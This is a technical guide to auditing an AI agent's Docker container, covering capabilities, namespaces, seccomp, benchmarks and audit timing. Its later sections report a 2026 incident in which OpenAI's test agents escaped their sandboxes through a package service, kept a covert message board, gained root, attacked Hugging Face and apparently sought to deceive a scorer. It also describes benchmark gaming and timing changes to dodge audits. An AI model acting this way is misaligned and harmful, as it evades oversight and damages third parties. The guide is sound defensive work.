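| `8` | 1000 | 27 | MKNOD |
| `a` | 1010 | 29, 31 | AUDIT_WRITE, SETFCAP |

The capability mask `00000000a80425fb` contains 14 capabilities, and the command `capsh --decode=00000000a80425fb` prints their names. Docker's *Running containers* lists the same 14 as the current default, but an auditor should still compare the names with the documentation for the installed version.

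CAP_SYS_ADMIN is bit 21, the second bit of the digit that covers bits 20 to 23. Adding it changes that digit from 0 to 2, and the mask from `00000000a80425fb` to `00000000a82425fb`. The two are easy to confuse in a long log, although the second includes the broadest capability in Linux. A script can test the bit directly:

```
$ echo $(( 0xa82425fb >> 21 & 1 ))
1
```

The mask for "all capabilities" depends on the kernel. If `/proc/sys/kernel/cap_last_cap` contains 40, there are 41 capabilities and the full mask is `000001ffffffffff`. On an older kernel where the file contains 37, the full mask is `0000003fffffffff`. A script that searches only for the first mask would miss a fully privileged process on the older kernel.

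### Whether root inside is root on the host

A user namespace can map the container's user IDs to different ones on the host. The map is in `/proc/PID/uid_map`:

```
$ cat /proc/48213/uid_map
         0          0 4294967295
```

The three columns are the first ID inside the container, the first ID outside it and the number of IDs in the range. Here the first two columns match, so user 1000 in the container is user 1000 on the host, and root in the container would be root on the host. Docker can map the container's root to an unprivileged host user, but this feature is off by default. With it on, the line might be `0 100000 65536`. Root inside would then be user 100000 outside, and the agent's user 1000 would be user 101000. `gid_map` has the same format for groups.

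The kernel uses the user-namespace map to translate the IDs in `Uid` for whoever opens the file, so an auditor on the host would see 101000 for a mapped container where the engine record has 1000. This difference is expected. An operator can also exempt one container from the mapping with `--userns=host`, so an engine-wide setting does not prove that a particular container is mapped. Under rootless Docker, root in the container usually corresponds to the ordinary user who runs the engine.

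The operator also needs to know a process's user namespace to interpret its capability mask. A process that creates a new user namespace receives a full set of capabilities inside it, but they apply only to resources that belong to that namespace. Its `CapEff` line looks the same as that of a fully privileged process on the host. To tell the two apart, the operator can compare the process's `user` link with that of the host's process 1. A full mask is far more serious if the links match.

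### Labels, devices and shared namespaces

The access control label has its own file:

```
$ cat /proc/48213/attr/current
docker-default (enforce)
```

This matches the baseline. `unconfined` would mean no AppArmor profile applies, and `(complain)` would mean the profile is in complain mode. On a host with SELinux, the file contains an SELinux label instead, usually of type `container_t` for an ordinary container. The label identifies a profile but does not include its rules, and an administrator can load different rules under the same name. An auditor who needs certainty has to check the profile file and when someone last loaded it.

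Each entry under `HostConfig.Devices` has a path on the host, a path in the container and a set of permissions. By default, Docker lets the container read the device, write to it and create device files for it. An auditor should judge the entry by the host path, because the two paths can differ. In one of Docker's examples, the host's disk `/dev/sda` appears in the container as `/dev/xvdc`. Graphics processors are often listed under `DeviceRequests`, and rules that cover a whole class of devices under `DeviceCgroupRules`. All three fields are empty in the example.

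With current control groups, the kernel enforces device rules through a small program attached to the container's group. Running `bpftool cgroup list` with the group's path shows that the program exists. Its rules are low-level instructions that few auditors will want to decode, but reading them does not disturb the agent.

For namespaces, the operator can compare each link with that of the host's first process:

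```
$ for ns in cgroup ipc mnt net pid time user uts
  do
    [ "$(sudo readlink /proc/1/ns/$ns)" = \
      "$(sudo readlink /proc/48213/ns/$ns)" ] && echo "$ns shared"
  done
time shared
user shared
```

Docker shares both of these namespaces with the host by default, and the ID map is one-to-one because the user namespace is shared. Any other name in the output would be a finding. With a shared `pid` namespace, the agent could see every process on the host, and with a shared `ipc` namespace it could use some of the channels through which host programs exchange data. `lsns` prints the namespace numbers for the whole machine, in the format that Infosec Institute uses to introduce Docker's namespaces. These numbers help to find containers that share a namespace with each other.

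### Why "Privileged: false" is a weak test

With `--privileged`, Docker gives the container all capabilities and access to all devices, and loosens AppArmor or SELinux so that the container has nearly the same access to the host as a process outside it. Docker also turns off the seccomp filter and the protection of kernel files in `/proc` and `/sys`. In 2024, contributors to Docker's documentation changed the option's heading from "Full container capabilities" to the more accurate "Escalate container privileges".

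An operator can make most of these changes separately, and `HostConfig.Privileged` will still be `false`. For example, one command in Docker's documentation combines `--cap-add=ALL` with `--cap-drop=MKNOD`, which gives the container every capability except `MKNOD`.

People also weaken containers in this way for ordinary reasons. Docker gives the example of `sshfs`, a program that mounts a remote directory and needs both CAP_SYS_ADMIN and the device `/dev/fuse`. Docker also adjusts its default seccomp filter to the capabilities that an operator adds, so adding CAP_SYS_ADMIN allows system calls that the filter would otherwise block. On a host with AppArmor, the `docker-default` profile still forbids mounting, so an operator who wants `sshfs` to work may disable that profile too.

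The operator should read the separate settings together:

```
$ docker inspect agent-42 | jq -c '.[0].HostConfig |
    {Privileged, CapAdd, CapDrop, SecurityOpt},
    {Devices, PidMode, IpcMode, UsernsMode}'
{"Privileged":false,"CapAdd":null,"CapDrop":null,"SecurityOpt":["no-new-privileges"]}
{"Devices":[],"PidMode":"","IpcMode":"private","UsernsMode":""}
```

Some settings are serious alone and others mainly in combination. These deserve immediate attention in an agent's container:

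| Setting or combination | What it can expose |
| - | - |
| CAP_SYS_MODULE | The host's kernel, because the process can load code into it |
| CAP_SYS_ADMIN with no seccomp filter or access control profile | Mounts and many other kernel functions |
| CAP_SYS_PTRACE with the host's process namespace | The memory and secrets of host processes |
| CAP_NET_ADMIN with the host's network | The host's routes and firewall rules |
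| CAP_DAC_READ_SEARCH with a host directory | Files that permissions would otherwise protect |
| A disk device with root or the disk's group | Every file on the disk |
| CAP_MKNOD with a broad device rule | Every device that the rule covers |
| Unmapped root with a writable host directory | Files that belong to root on the host |

The table assumes that the container has no user-ID map and that the capabilities are in effect. When an operator adds a capability to a container that runs as user 1000, the capability usually appears in `CapBnd` but not in `CapEff`, so the agent may not have every capability listed in `CapAdd`. Any such list should also include the control socket, although using it requires no capability.

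`Privileged: true` can also overstate the danger. According to Red Hat, the flag turns off the engine's protections but gives the container no more privilege than the user who launched it. If an ordinary user starts a privileged container with a rootless engine such as Podman, its processes can do no more to the host than that user can. Docker's engine normally runs as root, so a privileged container there is as dangerous as the flag suggests.

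### What a seccomp value of 2 leaves out

`Seccomp` is 0 when no filter applies, 1 in a strict mode that allows only a few system calls, and 2 when the process has at least one filter. A filter that blocks a single harmless call and Docker's long allowlist both produce a 2. `Seccomp_filters` gives the number of filters, not their rules. A number above 1 is usually harmless, because programs such as browsers add their own filters and an extra filter can only restrict a process further.

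Docker's default seccomp filter varies with the kernel version, the container's capabilities and the version of Docker. For example, Docker blocks the `ptrace` call on kernels before 4.8, where a process could use it to get around seccomp, and allows it on later ones.

The kernel can return the rules of a seccomp filter, but only to a process with CAP_SYS_ADMIN that is tracing the target. Tracing stops the agent's process and may cause errors in it, so it is more practical to look up which filter the engine requested. In the example, `SecurityOpt` has no seccomp entry, so Docker used the engine's default. An administrator can replace that default for all containers, and `docker info` shows whether it is the built-in one. For a custom profile, `SecurityOpt` contains the rules as they were when the container was created.

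The operator can read the rules for this container in the runtime's `config.json`, starting with the default action:

```
$ sudo jq '.linux.seccomp.defaultAction' \
    /run/containerd/io.containerd.runtime.v2.task/moby/3f9c[...]/config.json
"SCMP_ACT_ERRNO"
```

This value means that the filter rejects every call for which it has no rule, as an allowlist should. With `SCMP_ACT_ALLOW`, the filter would allow those calls, and the kernel state would still show `Seccomp: 2`. To check the rest, the operator can start a second container with the same options on the same host and compare the `seccomp` sections of the two files. If they match and every process in `agent-42` has at least one filter, the intended filter is very probably in force, although the runtime may not have loaded what the file contains.

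### The 14 capabilities in agent-42

The baseline requires the operator to drop all capabilities, but `CapDrop` is `null`, so whoever created the container left out `--cap-drop=ALL` and Docker applied its default set of 14. Cormack's *If container will run as non root user* explains that when a container runs as a non-root user, Docker empties the permitted and effective sets of its first process before that process starts. The agent runs as user 1000, so the default capabilities remain only in the bounding set.

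The finding is real but not urgent. No process in the container can use the 14 capabilities now, and NoNewPrivs prevents processes from gaining them by starting a program. However, the container depends on that one bit. If someone recreated the container without no-new-privileges, a set-user-ID-root program or a root shell from `docker exec` would receive all 14. If someone recreated it as root to get past a failed installation, the agent's loop would have them from the start. It could read and change any file in `/srv/shared` regardless of permissions (CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE) and send forged packets on `build-net` (CAP_NET_RAW).

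Docker warns that its default capabilities and mounts may provide incomplete isolation, alone or together with a kernel flaw, and recommends removing every capability that a program does not need. The default capability set is a compromise that lets most existing software run. Red Hat notes that the runtime specification's default set is smaller, containing only CAP_AUDIT_WRITE, CAP_KILL and CAP_NET_BIND_SERVICE.

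An operator cannot remove capabilities from a running container with `docker update`, so they have to recreate it with `--cap-drop=ALL`. This should not break the agent's work, since none of its processes had the capabilities in effect. Fixing the shared mount and the registry token also requires a new container, so the operator can correct all three at once. Afterwards, `CapBnd` should be zero in every thread.

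## Comparing findings with a baseline

The audit of `agent-42` found four differences from its baseline: a shared mount, a shared token, a second network and 14 leftover capabilities. Other containers may need a shared directory or two networks, and Docker grants the same 14 capabilities by default. These settings count as findings only because the baseline records what this container needs. An operator without a baseline usually uses a general benchmark instead, which can give the opposite result for the same setting.

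### General rules for containers

The best-known rules for Docker come from the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit that publishes configuration guides. The security vendor Wazuh lists 117 rules in version 1.7.0 of the CIS Docker Benchmark. Of these, 32 concern running containers, including rules on privileged mode, the host's network, memory limits and the control socket. The others cover the host, the engine, images and Docker's clustering feature.

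Scripts automate most of this work. Wazuh's product checks 98 of the rules and leaves 19 for a person to check, including the two on `docker exec` sessions that run as root or with extended privileges. Docker offers a free script, Docker Bench for Security, whose 1.6.0 release follows version 1.6.0 of the benchmark. An audit report has to give the benchmark version, because rule numbers change between versions. Rule 5.22 covers the seccomp filter in version 1.7.0, but it covers privileged exec sessions in Tenable's *Ensure that docker exec commands are not used with the privileged option*.

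Kubernetes has general security rules for pods, the Pod Security Standards, with three levels. The Privileged level has no restrictions. The Baseline level forbids well-known ways to gain higher privileges, such as privileged mode and sharing the host's namespaces. The Restricted level also requires a non-root user, a seccomp filter, no privilege escalation and the removal of all capabilities, though a pod may add back the one for binding to low-numbered ports. A controller built into Kubernetes compares each pod object with the level chosen for its Kubernetes namespace, and can reject the pod, warn the user or write a log entry.

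General rules still depend on local decisions. The introduction to the CIS container rules, reproduced in Powerpipe's *5 Container Runtime Configuration*, recommends reviewing settings in line with the organisation's own security policy. A check in STIG Viewer's *Docker Enterprise 2.x Linux/UNIX Security Technical Implementation Guide* (2021), a US military configuration guide, requires operators to list a container's capabilities in a written security plan.

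### What two of the rules test

For the CIS rule against privileged containers, Datadog gives this command:

```
$ docker ps --quiet --all | xargs docker inspect \
    --format '{{ .Name }}: Privileged={{ .HostConfig.Privileged }}'
[...]
/agent-42: Privileged=false
```

`agent-42` passes. The command reads only the `Privileged` field, so it misses capabilities that someone added separately and privileged exec sessions.

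The military guide uses almost the same command but adds a step that discards every line containing `ucp`, `kube` or `dtr`, apparently to skip the cluster's own management containers. This step has no effect because `docker ps --quiet` prints only container IDs, which are hexadecimal and cannot contain those strings. The mistake causes only false alarms, but a similar one could hide a real fault, so an operator should test each automated check on a container known to fail it.

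Datadog's rule on no-new-privileges, *The container should restrict acquiring additional privileges via suid or sgid bits*, reads a different field, `HostConfig.SecurityOpt`. In the example, this field contains `no-new-privileges`, so the container passes again. But if an administrator turns the protection on for all containers through the engine's configuration, `SecurityOpt` stays empty, and a scanner would fail a protected container. Docker also accepts the value `no-new-privileges:false`, which a script that searches only for the option's name would pass. In both cases, reading `NoNewPrivs` for every thread shows whether the protection is on. A container that starts as root with every capability can still pass this check.

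### One container, two verdicts

`agent-42` also passes the CIS rules on sensitive host directories, the host's network, Docker's default bridge and the control socket. Of its four deviations, a CIS scan would probably report only the leftover capabilities, and only if the scanner flags undropped capabilities as well as added ones. `/srv/shared` is not on the list of sensitive directories. No rule for running containers covers a token in an environment variable or a second network that a colleague created.

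A container can also match the example's baseline exactly and still fail the CIS rules on CPU priority and health checks, because the baseline covers neither. Under Kubernetes, the approved `/workspace` mount would fail both the Baseline and Restricted levels, which forbid all host directory mounts. The operator would have to use another kind of storage or record an exception.

The verdicts differ because most general rules name things that are wrong in almost any container, whereas a specific baseline names what is allowed in this one. Anything the baseline omits is then a finding, even if no benchmark author ever thought of it. If the operator writes the baseline and the audit's findings as sorted lists with one fact per line, an ordinary text comparison reveals all four deviations:

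```
$ diff baseline.txt found.txt | grep '^[<>]'
< capbnd 0000000000000000
> capbnd 00000000a80425fb
> env REGISTRY_TOKEN
> mount /srv/shared /shared rw
> network build-net
```

The benchmark is still useful for finding gaps in the baseline. One CIS rule requires that containers do not share the host's user namespace. The example's baseline has no row for this, and the kernel state shows that `agent-42` does share it. The operator could add a row or record why sharing is acceptable. A scanner that only looks for the value `host` in `UsernsMode` would pass this container because the field is empty.

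### Pass, fail and not determined

A row of the baseline passes if the evidence shows that the setting matches, and fails if it shows that the setting differs. Otherwise the result is "not determined", for example because the auditor lacked permission to read a file or because an old kernel doesn't expose the value.

Four of the example's twelve rows fail: bind mounts, credentials, network and capabilities. Six pass, including the resource limits, which the operator can read from the control group's own files:

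```
$ cd /sys/fs/cgroup/system.slice/docker-3f9c[...].scope
$ cat memory.max pids.max
2147483648
100
```

The other two rows are undetermined. Nobody has yet compared the seccomp filter's rules with those of a fresh container. The operator has searched the mounted directories for the control socket but has not checked whether Docker also accepts commands over the network. An operator who counted both rows as passes would report eight of twelve and make the control socket row look settled, even though access to Docker could give the agent root on the host.

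Auditors should exclude rules that do not apply before counting results. In O'Reilly's *Container runtime*, a chapter of a Docker handbook, Docker Bench warns that two containers on an Ubuntu machine have no SELinux options. The warning is a false positive because the machine uses AppArmor instead, and the AppArmor check passes.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, compare five sandbox products and count an inconclusive test as neither a pass nor a fail. One of their tests checked for signs that a sandbox revealed the host's capability set to the code inside it. In two products, the sandboxed code and the test program on the host both ran as root with every capability. Their capability sets would have matched even without a leak, so the match was inconclusive.

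A requirement with several parts fails if any part fails, even if other parts are unknown. If no part fails but at least one is unknown, the whole requirement is not determined. A scanner that reports only pass or fail has to report unknown cases as one or the other, and its users should find out which.

### Ranking the four deviations

In tests published in March 2026, language models could exploit well-known container misconfigurations, so those deserve attention before unusual or theoretical ones. A finding's rank also depends on what else is wrong in the same container.

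For example, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, a system in which an AI agent audits the benchmarks that developers use to measure other agents. BenchJack studies a benchmark's code, looks for eight classes of flaw and then tries to get a high score without solving any tasks. It reported 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and reached near-perfect scores on nine of them.

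Excessive permissions are one of the eight classes, but they were not the main flaw in any of the ten benchmarks. Wang and colleagues rate them by what they make possible. In AgentBench, one container ran as root with the host's control socket mounted, although its task needed neither. A separate flaw in the scoring code let an agent run its own commands in that container. With both flaws, an agent could have taken control of the host as well as cheated on the test.

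Most of the flaws that BenchJack exploited were in the scoring process and would not appear in a container's settings. The accompanying checklist is closer to a configuration audit. Five of its 30 questions concern sandbox permissions, and one recommends auditing permissions for each task instead of applying a single permissive default to all.

For `agent-42`, the ranking could look like this:

| Rank | Deviation | Effect alone | Effect in combination |
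| - | - | - | - |
| 1 | Shared token | The holder can publish packages, and the token never expires | `build-net` gives the agent a route to the registry |
| 2 | Second network | Data can leave for any HTTPS server | The token becomes usable, and files from other jobs can leave too |
| 3 | Shared mount | The agent can change files that other jobs use | The mount supplies the token and connects agents that have different networks |
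| 4 | Default capabilities | None while no-new-privileges is set | A root process could change any file in the shared directory and forge packets on `build-net` |

The token comes first because its misuse could harm people who install the packages, and because three containers hold it. The default capabilities come last, although they are the only deviation a CIS scan would likely report.

Repairs can follow a different order. The operator should start by disconnecting `build-net`, which takes one command and breaks up the most dangerous combination. The operator should revoke the token immediately afterward, because the agent can still pass it through `/srv/shared` to a container with another outbound connection. The operator can recreate the container last to fix the mount and the capabilities.

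### Scoring sandbox products

Operators often choose a sandbox product before they write a baseline, and they cannot tell much from the product's name about how well it will confine an agent. In an overview for its agent software, Anthropic rates the isolation strength of Docker containers as "Setup dependent".

Andronchik and Lokhmakov installed the five products on one Linux server with default settings and checked each for seven protections: a seccomp filter, AppArmor, SELinux, a user namespace, reduced capabilities, no-new-privileges and a process limit. In 8 of the 35 combinations, the protection was in force by default. In 16, an operator could add it without changing the product's code, and in 6 the operator could not. The remaining 5 concerned SELinux, which did not apply because the server used AppArmor.

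Five of the six cases that need a code change were in Daytona, the only one of the five products that uses ordinary containers. Its software always requests privileged mode, which rules out four of the protections. Daytona passed only one check, because the container's first process has no capabilities, but privileged mode would restore them for commands that start later.

The researchers made the opposite error with another product, arrakis. Its main thread has no seccomp filter, so in earlier runs they recorded the protection as missing. When they checked every thread, they found a filter on 32 of 33.

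These numbers are not a ranking of the products. Three of the five rely on virtual machines, for which the seven protections are only a second line of defence, and the researchers deliberately calculate no overall score. The numbers also cannot show how common misconfigurations are among containers in use, because they cover only five products at their default settings.

The blogger georgebuilds, in *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, proposes a broader scoring system with seven layers: compute isolation, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over the agent's actions, and logging. Each layer receives a strength from 0 to 4, and a separate score for how finely an operator can adjust it. Parts of `agent-42` illustrate the strength scale:

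| Strength | Meaning | Example in `agent-42` |
| - | - | - |
| 0 | Nothing enforces the restriction | Outgoing HTTPS through `build-net` |
| 1 | The process can ignore it | The variable `MODEL_PROXY_URL` |
| 2 | Software outside the process's control enforces it | The forwarding rules of the model proxy |
| 3 | The kernel enforces it and the process cannot undo it | The seccomp filter |
| 4 | The protected thing is not in the sandbox at all | The model-API key |

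A system described as "sandboxed" can still have weaknesses, and separate scores show where they are. E2B, a service that runs agents' code in small virtual machines, scores 4 for compute isolation but 1 for credentials, because the agent can read secrets from its environment variables. According to georgebuilds, the most common setup is a strong virtual machine with an open network and readable credentials, and it gives people false confidence.

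For products used together, the taxonomy takes the higher score in each layer. This works when the agent has to get past both controls, but not when each control covers a different route out. In the example, `agent-net` alone would get a high network score and `build-net` would get a 0. The agent can use either network, so the lower score applies.

The scores are provisional. georgebuilds has published 26 and marks the taxonomy as awaiting community review. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of the software vendor Coder notes that nearly all the scores come from documentation, not tests. He also tried to score the environment that OpenAI's models left in July, using only public information, and found nothing about its resource limits or files.

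Under the taxonomy, a sandbox guards against data theft only if files, network and credentials all score at least 2. The Coder executive concluded that nobody could confirm this for OpenAI's environment because the necessary information was missing. But he also guessed that credentials would score 0 or 1. If he is right, the environment fails the requirement regardless of its file and network scores.

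### Checking settings before the container starts

An audit of a running container finds a fault after the agent has had time to use it. The operator can instead compare the requested settings with the baseline before creating the container, and refuse to start it if they differ. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) recommend such a check in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, which studied 470 security advisories for OpenClaw, the framework used on the nine audited machines at the healthcare company. Of the advisories, 39 concerned the container boundary, including 2 rated critical and 14 rated high in severity. These figures count reported flaws in OpenClaw and don't measure what share of its users had misconfigured containers.

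In one case, OpenClaw passed mount and network settings to Docker without checking them, although a malicious plugin or an agent with access to the settings could have changed them. If either had done so, an auditor comparing the engine record with the kernel state would have found that they matched, because Docker would have applied exactly what OpenClaw requested. To detect the change, the auditor would have needed to compare the settings with a baseline that the agent and its plugins could not edit.

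OpenClaw's developers added a 208-line module that rejects mounts of sensitive host paths and of directories that contain them. Suwansathit and colleagues also recommend disabling network access by default and making it impossible to switch off seccomp or AppArmor. Mount checks like this module also need testing. The shortened version in their paper would accept a mount of the host's entire root directory because of how it compares paths, though the full module may well handle that case.

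The module's list of forbidden paths would also have allowed `/srv/shared`. A check against the example's own baseline would have rejected both that mount and the missing `--cap-drop=ALL`. The check could not have stopped the second network, because a colleague attached it an hour after the job began. It would also have missed the token, because the start-up script reads it from a file. Without the mount, however, the script would have had no file to read.

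### Auditing a sample of a fleet

An operator with thousands of containers may be able to examine only some of them in detail. If a share *p* of the fleet fails the baseline, the chance that *n* randomly chosen containers all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence, the operator sets this chance to 0.05 and solves for *p*:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

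If a random sample of 300 containers contains no faulty ones, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the fault rate is 0.0099, or about 1 percent. A fleet of 10,000 could therefore still have about 100 faulty containers. The limit is approximately 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of containers sampled, so lowering it to 0.1 percent takes a fault-free sample of about 3,000.

Undetermined results weaken this conclusion considerably. Suppose 280 containers pass and the auditor cannot read the other 20. Counting those 20 as passes gives the same limit of 1 percent, but if all 20 are faulty, the limit rises to nearly 10 percent. Leaving them out of the calculation is not safe either, because the unreadable containers may be the unusual ones.

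The formula also requires the operator to draw each container separately from the whole fleet. Containers from one template share its mistakes, so failures tend to cluster. If the operator picks 10 templates at random and inspects 30 identical containers from each, the 300 results amount to only 10 observations. Up to 26 percent of the templates could still be wrong.

Even a random sample can miss a small template. One that accounts for 0.5 percent of the fleet has a 22 percent chance of not appearing among 300 containers. If every container from it is faulty, the 1 percent limit is still correct on the day of the audit, but only until someone starts enough new containers from that template. The operator should therefore check every template once and use the random sample to look for containers that have changed since they started.

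## What a clean audit leaves open

Suppose the operator has repaired all four deviations. The recreated `agent-42` has no shared mount, no registry token, no capabilities and no connection to `build-net`. The operator has also confirmed that the seccomp rules match those of a fresh container and that Docker accepts no commands over the network, which settles the two undetermined rows. Because the test suite still needs packages, `agent-net` now has a package mirror, which the baseline lists as a second permitted destination. Every check passes, but the agent may still reach more than the baseline allows, because settings change between audits, software has flaws, permitted services have their own access, and an intruder on the host could falsify what the auditor reads.

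### Changes between audits

Suppose someone attaches the container to another network for a time *d*, and the operator audits it at regular intervals of *T*. If the attachment starts at a random point in the cycle, the wait until the next audit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *T*. The audit catches the attachment if the wait is shorter than *d*, so when *d* is below *T*:

probability of seeing the change = *d*/*T*

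With hourly audits, the operator has a 3/60, or 5 percent, chance of seeing a three-minute attachment. To raise that to 95 percent, the operator would have to audit about every 3 minutes and 10 seconds. Repeated changes are easier to catch. If someone repeats the three-minute attachment at 20 unrelated moments, the operator has a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent, chance of seeing it at least once with hourly audits.

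Serious changes can also be short-lived. On 19 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the company's own infrastructure and created a privileged pod with host files mounted. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) lists the pod's creation at 16:35 and the deletion of the agents' pods at 17:11. If the deletion included this pod, it existed for 36 minutes. An hourly audit would have had a 60 percent chance of detecting it, and a daily audit 2.5 percent.

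The formula does not hold if the change and the audit both follow a schedule. If a nightly job attaches the network at 02:10 for three minutes and the audits run on the hour, the operator will never see it. An agent that has noticed the audits could also time a change to fall between them. The operator can prevent both by making the gaps between audits random. If the gaps follow an exponential distribution with an average of *T*, an audit is equally likely at every moment, and the chance of seeing the change is 1 − e^(−*d*/*T*). In the example that is 4.9 percent, so making the audits unpredictable barely lowers the chance of detection.

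Docker's event log fills part of the gap. Docker issues an event when someone uses it to attach a network, start an exec session or restart a container. If the operator had checked these events during the first audit, the colleague's change would have appeared in a line like this:

```
$ docker events --since 24h --until "$(date +%s)" --filter type=network
2026-10-05T10:02:17[...] network connect 7d20[...] (container=3f9c[...], name=build-net, type=bridge)
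```

A Docker event records the time of a change but not the name of the person who made it. Docker returns only the last 256 events, which a busy host can produce in minutes, so the operator should leave `docker events` running and save its output on another machine.

Changes that bypass Docker, such as unloading an AppArmor profile or copying a password into a mounted directory, produce no Docker event. Detecting them requires continuous monitoring of the kernel and the host's files.

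### Flaws in the software that enforces the settings

The values `docker-default (enforce)` and `Seccomp: 2` show which restrictions the kernel has loaded for a process, but not whether the kernel applies them correctly in every case. A process that exploits a flaw in the kernel, the engine or a device driver may bypass the restrictions while the values stay the same.

In November 2025, the developers of runc disclosed three flaws that could let a malicious container break out to the host. The fixes are in versions 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3. Two of the flaws affected all earlier versions, and the third affected those since 1.0.0-rc3. One flaw could leave a container's process without its AppArmor or SELinux label even though `config.json` requested one. The engine record would not have revealed this, though an operator who read the label in `/proc` might have noticed.

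A Docker flaw from August 2025 undermines the baseline's control socket row. In Docker Desktop for Windows and Mac before version 4.44.3, a container could send commands to the Docker engine even if nobody had mounted the socket. Checking the mounts would not have revealed this access.

The best remedy is to record the versions of the kernel, engine and runtime in every audit and compare them with current security advisories. Three details can mislead the operator:

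- An installed kernel update usually has no effect until the machine restarts. `uname -r` shows the kernel that is running.
- Linux distributions often add a fix to an old version without changing its main version number. The operator should look up the full package version in the distribution's own advisories.
- Docker starts runc anew for each container. After an update, containers that the old version created keep the setup it gave them.

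Even a short delay in patching can leave a host open to attack. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents identified a recent, publicly known flaw in the kernel beneath one of the company's containers. They downloaded exploit code, adapted it to the machine and became root on the host. The kernel version revealed the flaw, but no container setting would have. Running current versions protects only against flaws that someone has reported and fixed.

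A separate kernel for each agent reduces the damage from a kernel flaw. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* recommends no longer running untrusted programs on a shared kernel, where a single bug is enough to let one break out. It also warns that user namespaces, a common way to harden containers, may increase the risk. A process in its own user namespace can use kernel functions that are otherwise closed to it, and some of those functions have flaws.

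Abhishek Bhardwaj of OpenAI made the case for separate kernels in a talk on 1 July about using small virtual machines as sandboxes for agents, according to The Stack, a technology news site. An agent that took over the kernel in such a machine would still have to get through the virtualisation software to reach the host. Bhardwaj said this made escape much harder but not impossible. A week later, OpenAI's agents found a route to the internet that did not go through the host.

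### How OpenAI's agents got out through a package service

OpenAI ran its evaluations in containers without direct internet access and controlled their network separately from the containers. Agents often need to install software, so OpenAI let them contact an internal copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package service, which downloaded packages from public registries for them. Many workloads logged in to it with the same credential, and some could also read websites through a controlled cache. `agent-42` now has a similar arrangement with its package mirror, apart from the shared credential.

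The trouble began during training, with tasks that agents could not complete. On 8 May, an agent needed files from Google Drive but could not access it. The agent tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed, but it wrote a file there while trying. Four days later, another agent was missing a file and left a note in Artifactory asking others to upload it. More agents found the notes and added their own, so agents in separate containers could now exchange messages. The shared credential allowed them to write to Artifactory, so they did not have to exploit any flaw.

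On 26 May, agents used a flaw in Artifactory to access the internet for the first time, relying partly on information from the message board. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI began training a new, highly persistent model on 11 June, and this model could read the messages that earlier models had left. On 26 June, agents in ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether models can exploit software flaws, used another flaw to become administrators of Artifactory, which let them run their own commands inside the service.

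OpenAI had several chances to stop this:

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
| - | - | - |
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent use the message board, and saw forbidden internet access | OpenAI's report describes no response |
| 27 June | A security tool detected a scan of the internal network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using Artifactory | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop |
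| 5 July | After Artifactory failed under the agents' activity, responders found an unauthorised account and signs of an administrator-level break-in | Staff took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it; evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual activity by Artifactory's internal accounts | Responders began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later |

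The decision of 27 June is the hardest to defend. The responders already knew that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to get into the network. They had found agents crossing a boundary that the container settings were supposed to enforce, yet the evaluation continued. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists this among several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

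On 5 July, the responders treated the break-in as a serious incident but repaired too little. They removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the requests agents could make. The incident response leaders did not yet understand how important the message board was. flyingpenguin's *Black Hat OpenAI Presentation Digs a Deeper Hole*, a critical blog post, objects that the rebuild left agents able to write to Artifactory.

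The rebuilt service came online early on 6 July. About 47 hours later, agents had internet access again, through a flaw that OpenAI did not know about. They also created a new message board by writing messages in folder names. On 9 July, one agent became root in the virtual machine that contained its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt, and the agent then got out through Artifactory.

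Once online, the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They found 14 working user credentials in a public dataset and combined them with flaws in Hugging Face's software. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran commands on 41 production servers, gained root access on at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single pod to administrator access in several clusters in less than 13 hours.

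Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI examining the incident for METR and reported on it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and 700 of them joined the attack. An auditor who inspected the sandboxes one at a time could not have seen that so many agents were working together.

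OpenAI writes that the agents attacked Hugging Face to look for solutions to their evaluation tasks. But the investigators at METR and Redwood Research told Forlini (*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026) that the agents could already produce an answer for every task, and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it. If they are right, an operator could not have prevented the attack just by making the answers unavailable on Hugging Face.

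Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not learn until 20 July that its own agents were responsible, when it reported some stolen credentials to Hugging Face and heard that the company had already replaced two of them because of the attack.

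### Whether better configuration would have prevented it

Several security specialists blame the way OpenAI set up its sandbox. Origo's *Emberi hiba okozhatta a mesterséges intelligencia szokatlan kibertámadását* (2026), a Hungarian summary of reporting by TechCrunch, quotes four of them. One, Martin Boone, would expect an isolated test environment to have no physical connection to the internet. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, says that letting every agent contact a shared, networked component is a classic isolation failure. The chief executive of the security company Securin says in SecurityBrief UK that OpenAI relied on isolation it had never tested against an autonomous attacker.

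Jason Keirstead of LangGuard AI argues in The Stack that the agents did not need a proxy that downloads packages, because they could have asked an operator, or another agent outside the sandbox, to put the packages in a read-only location.

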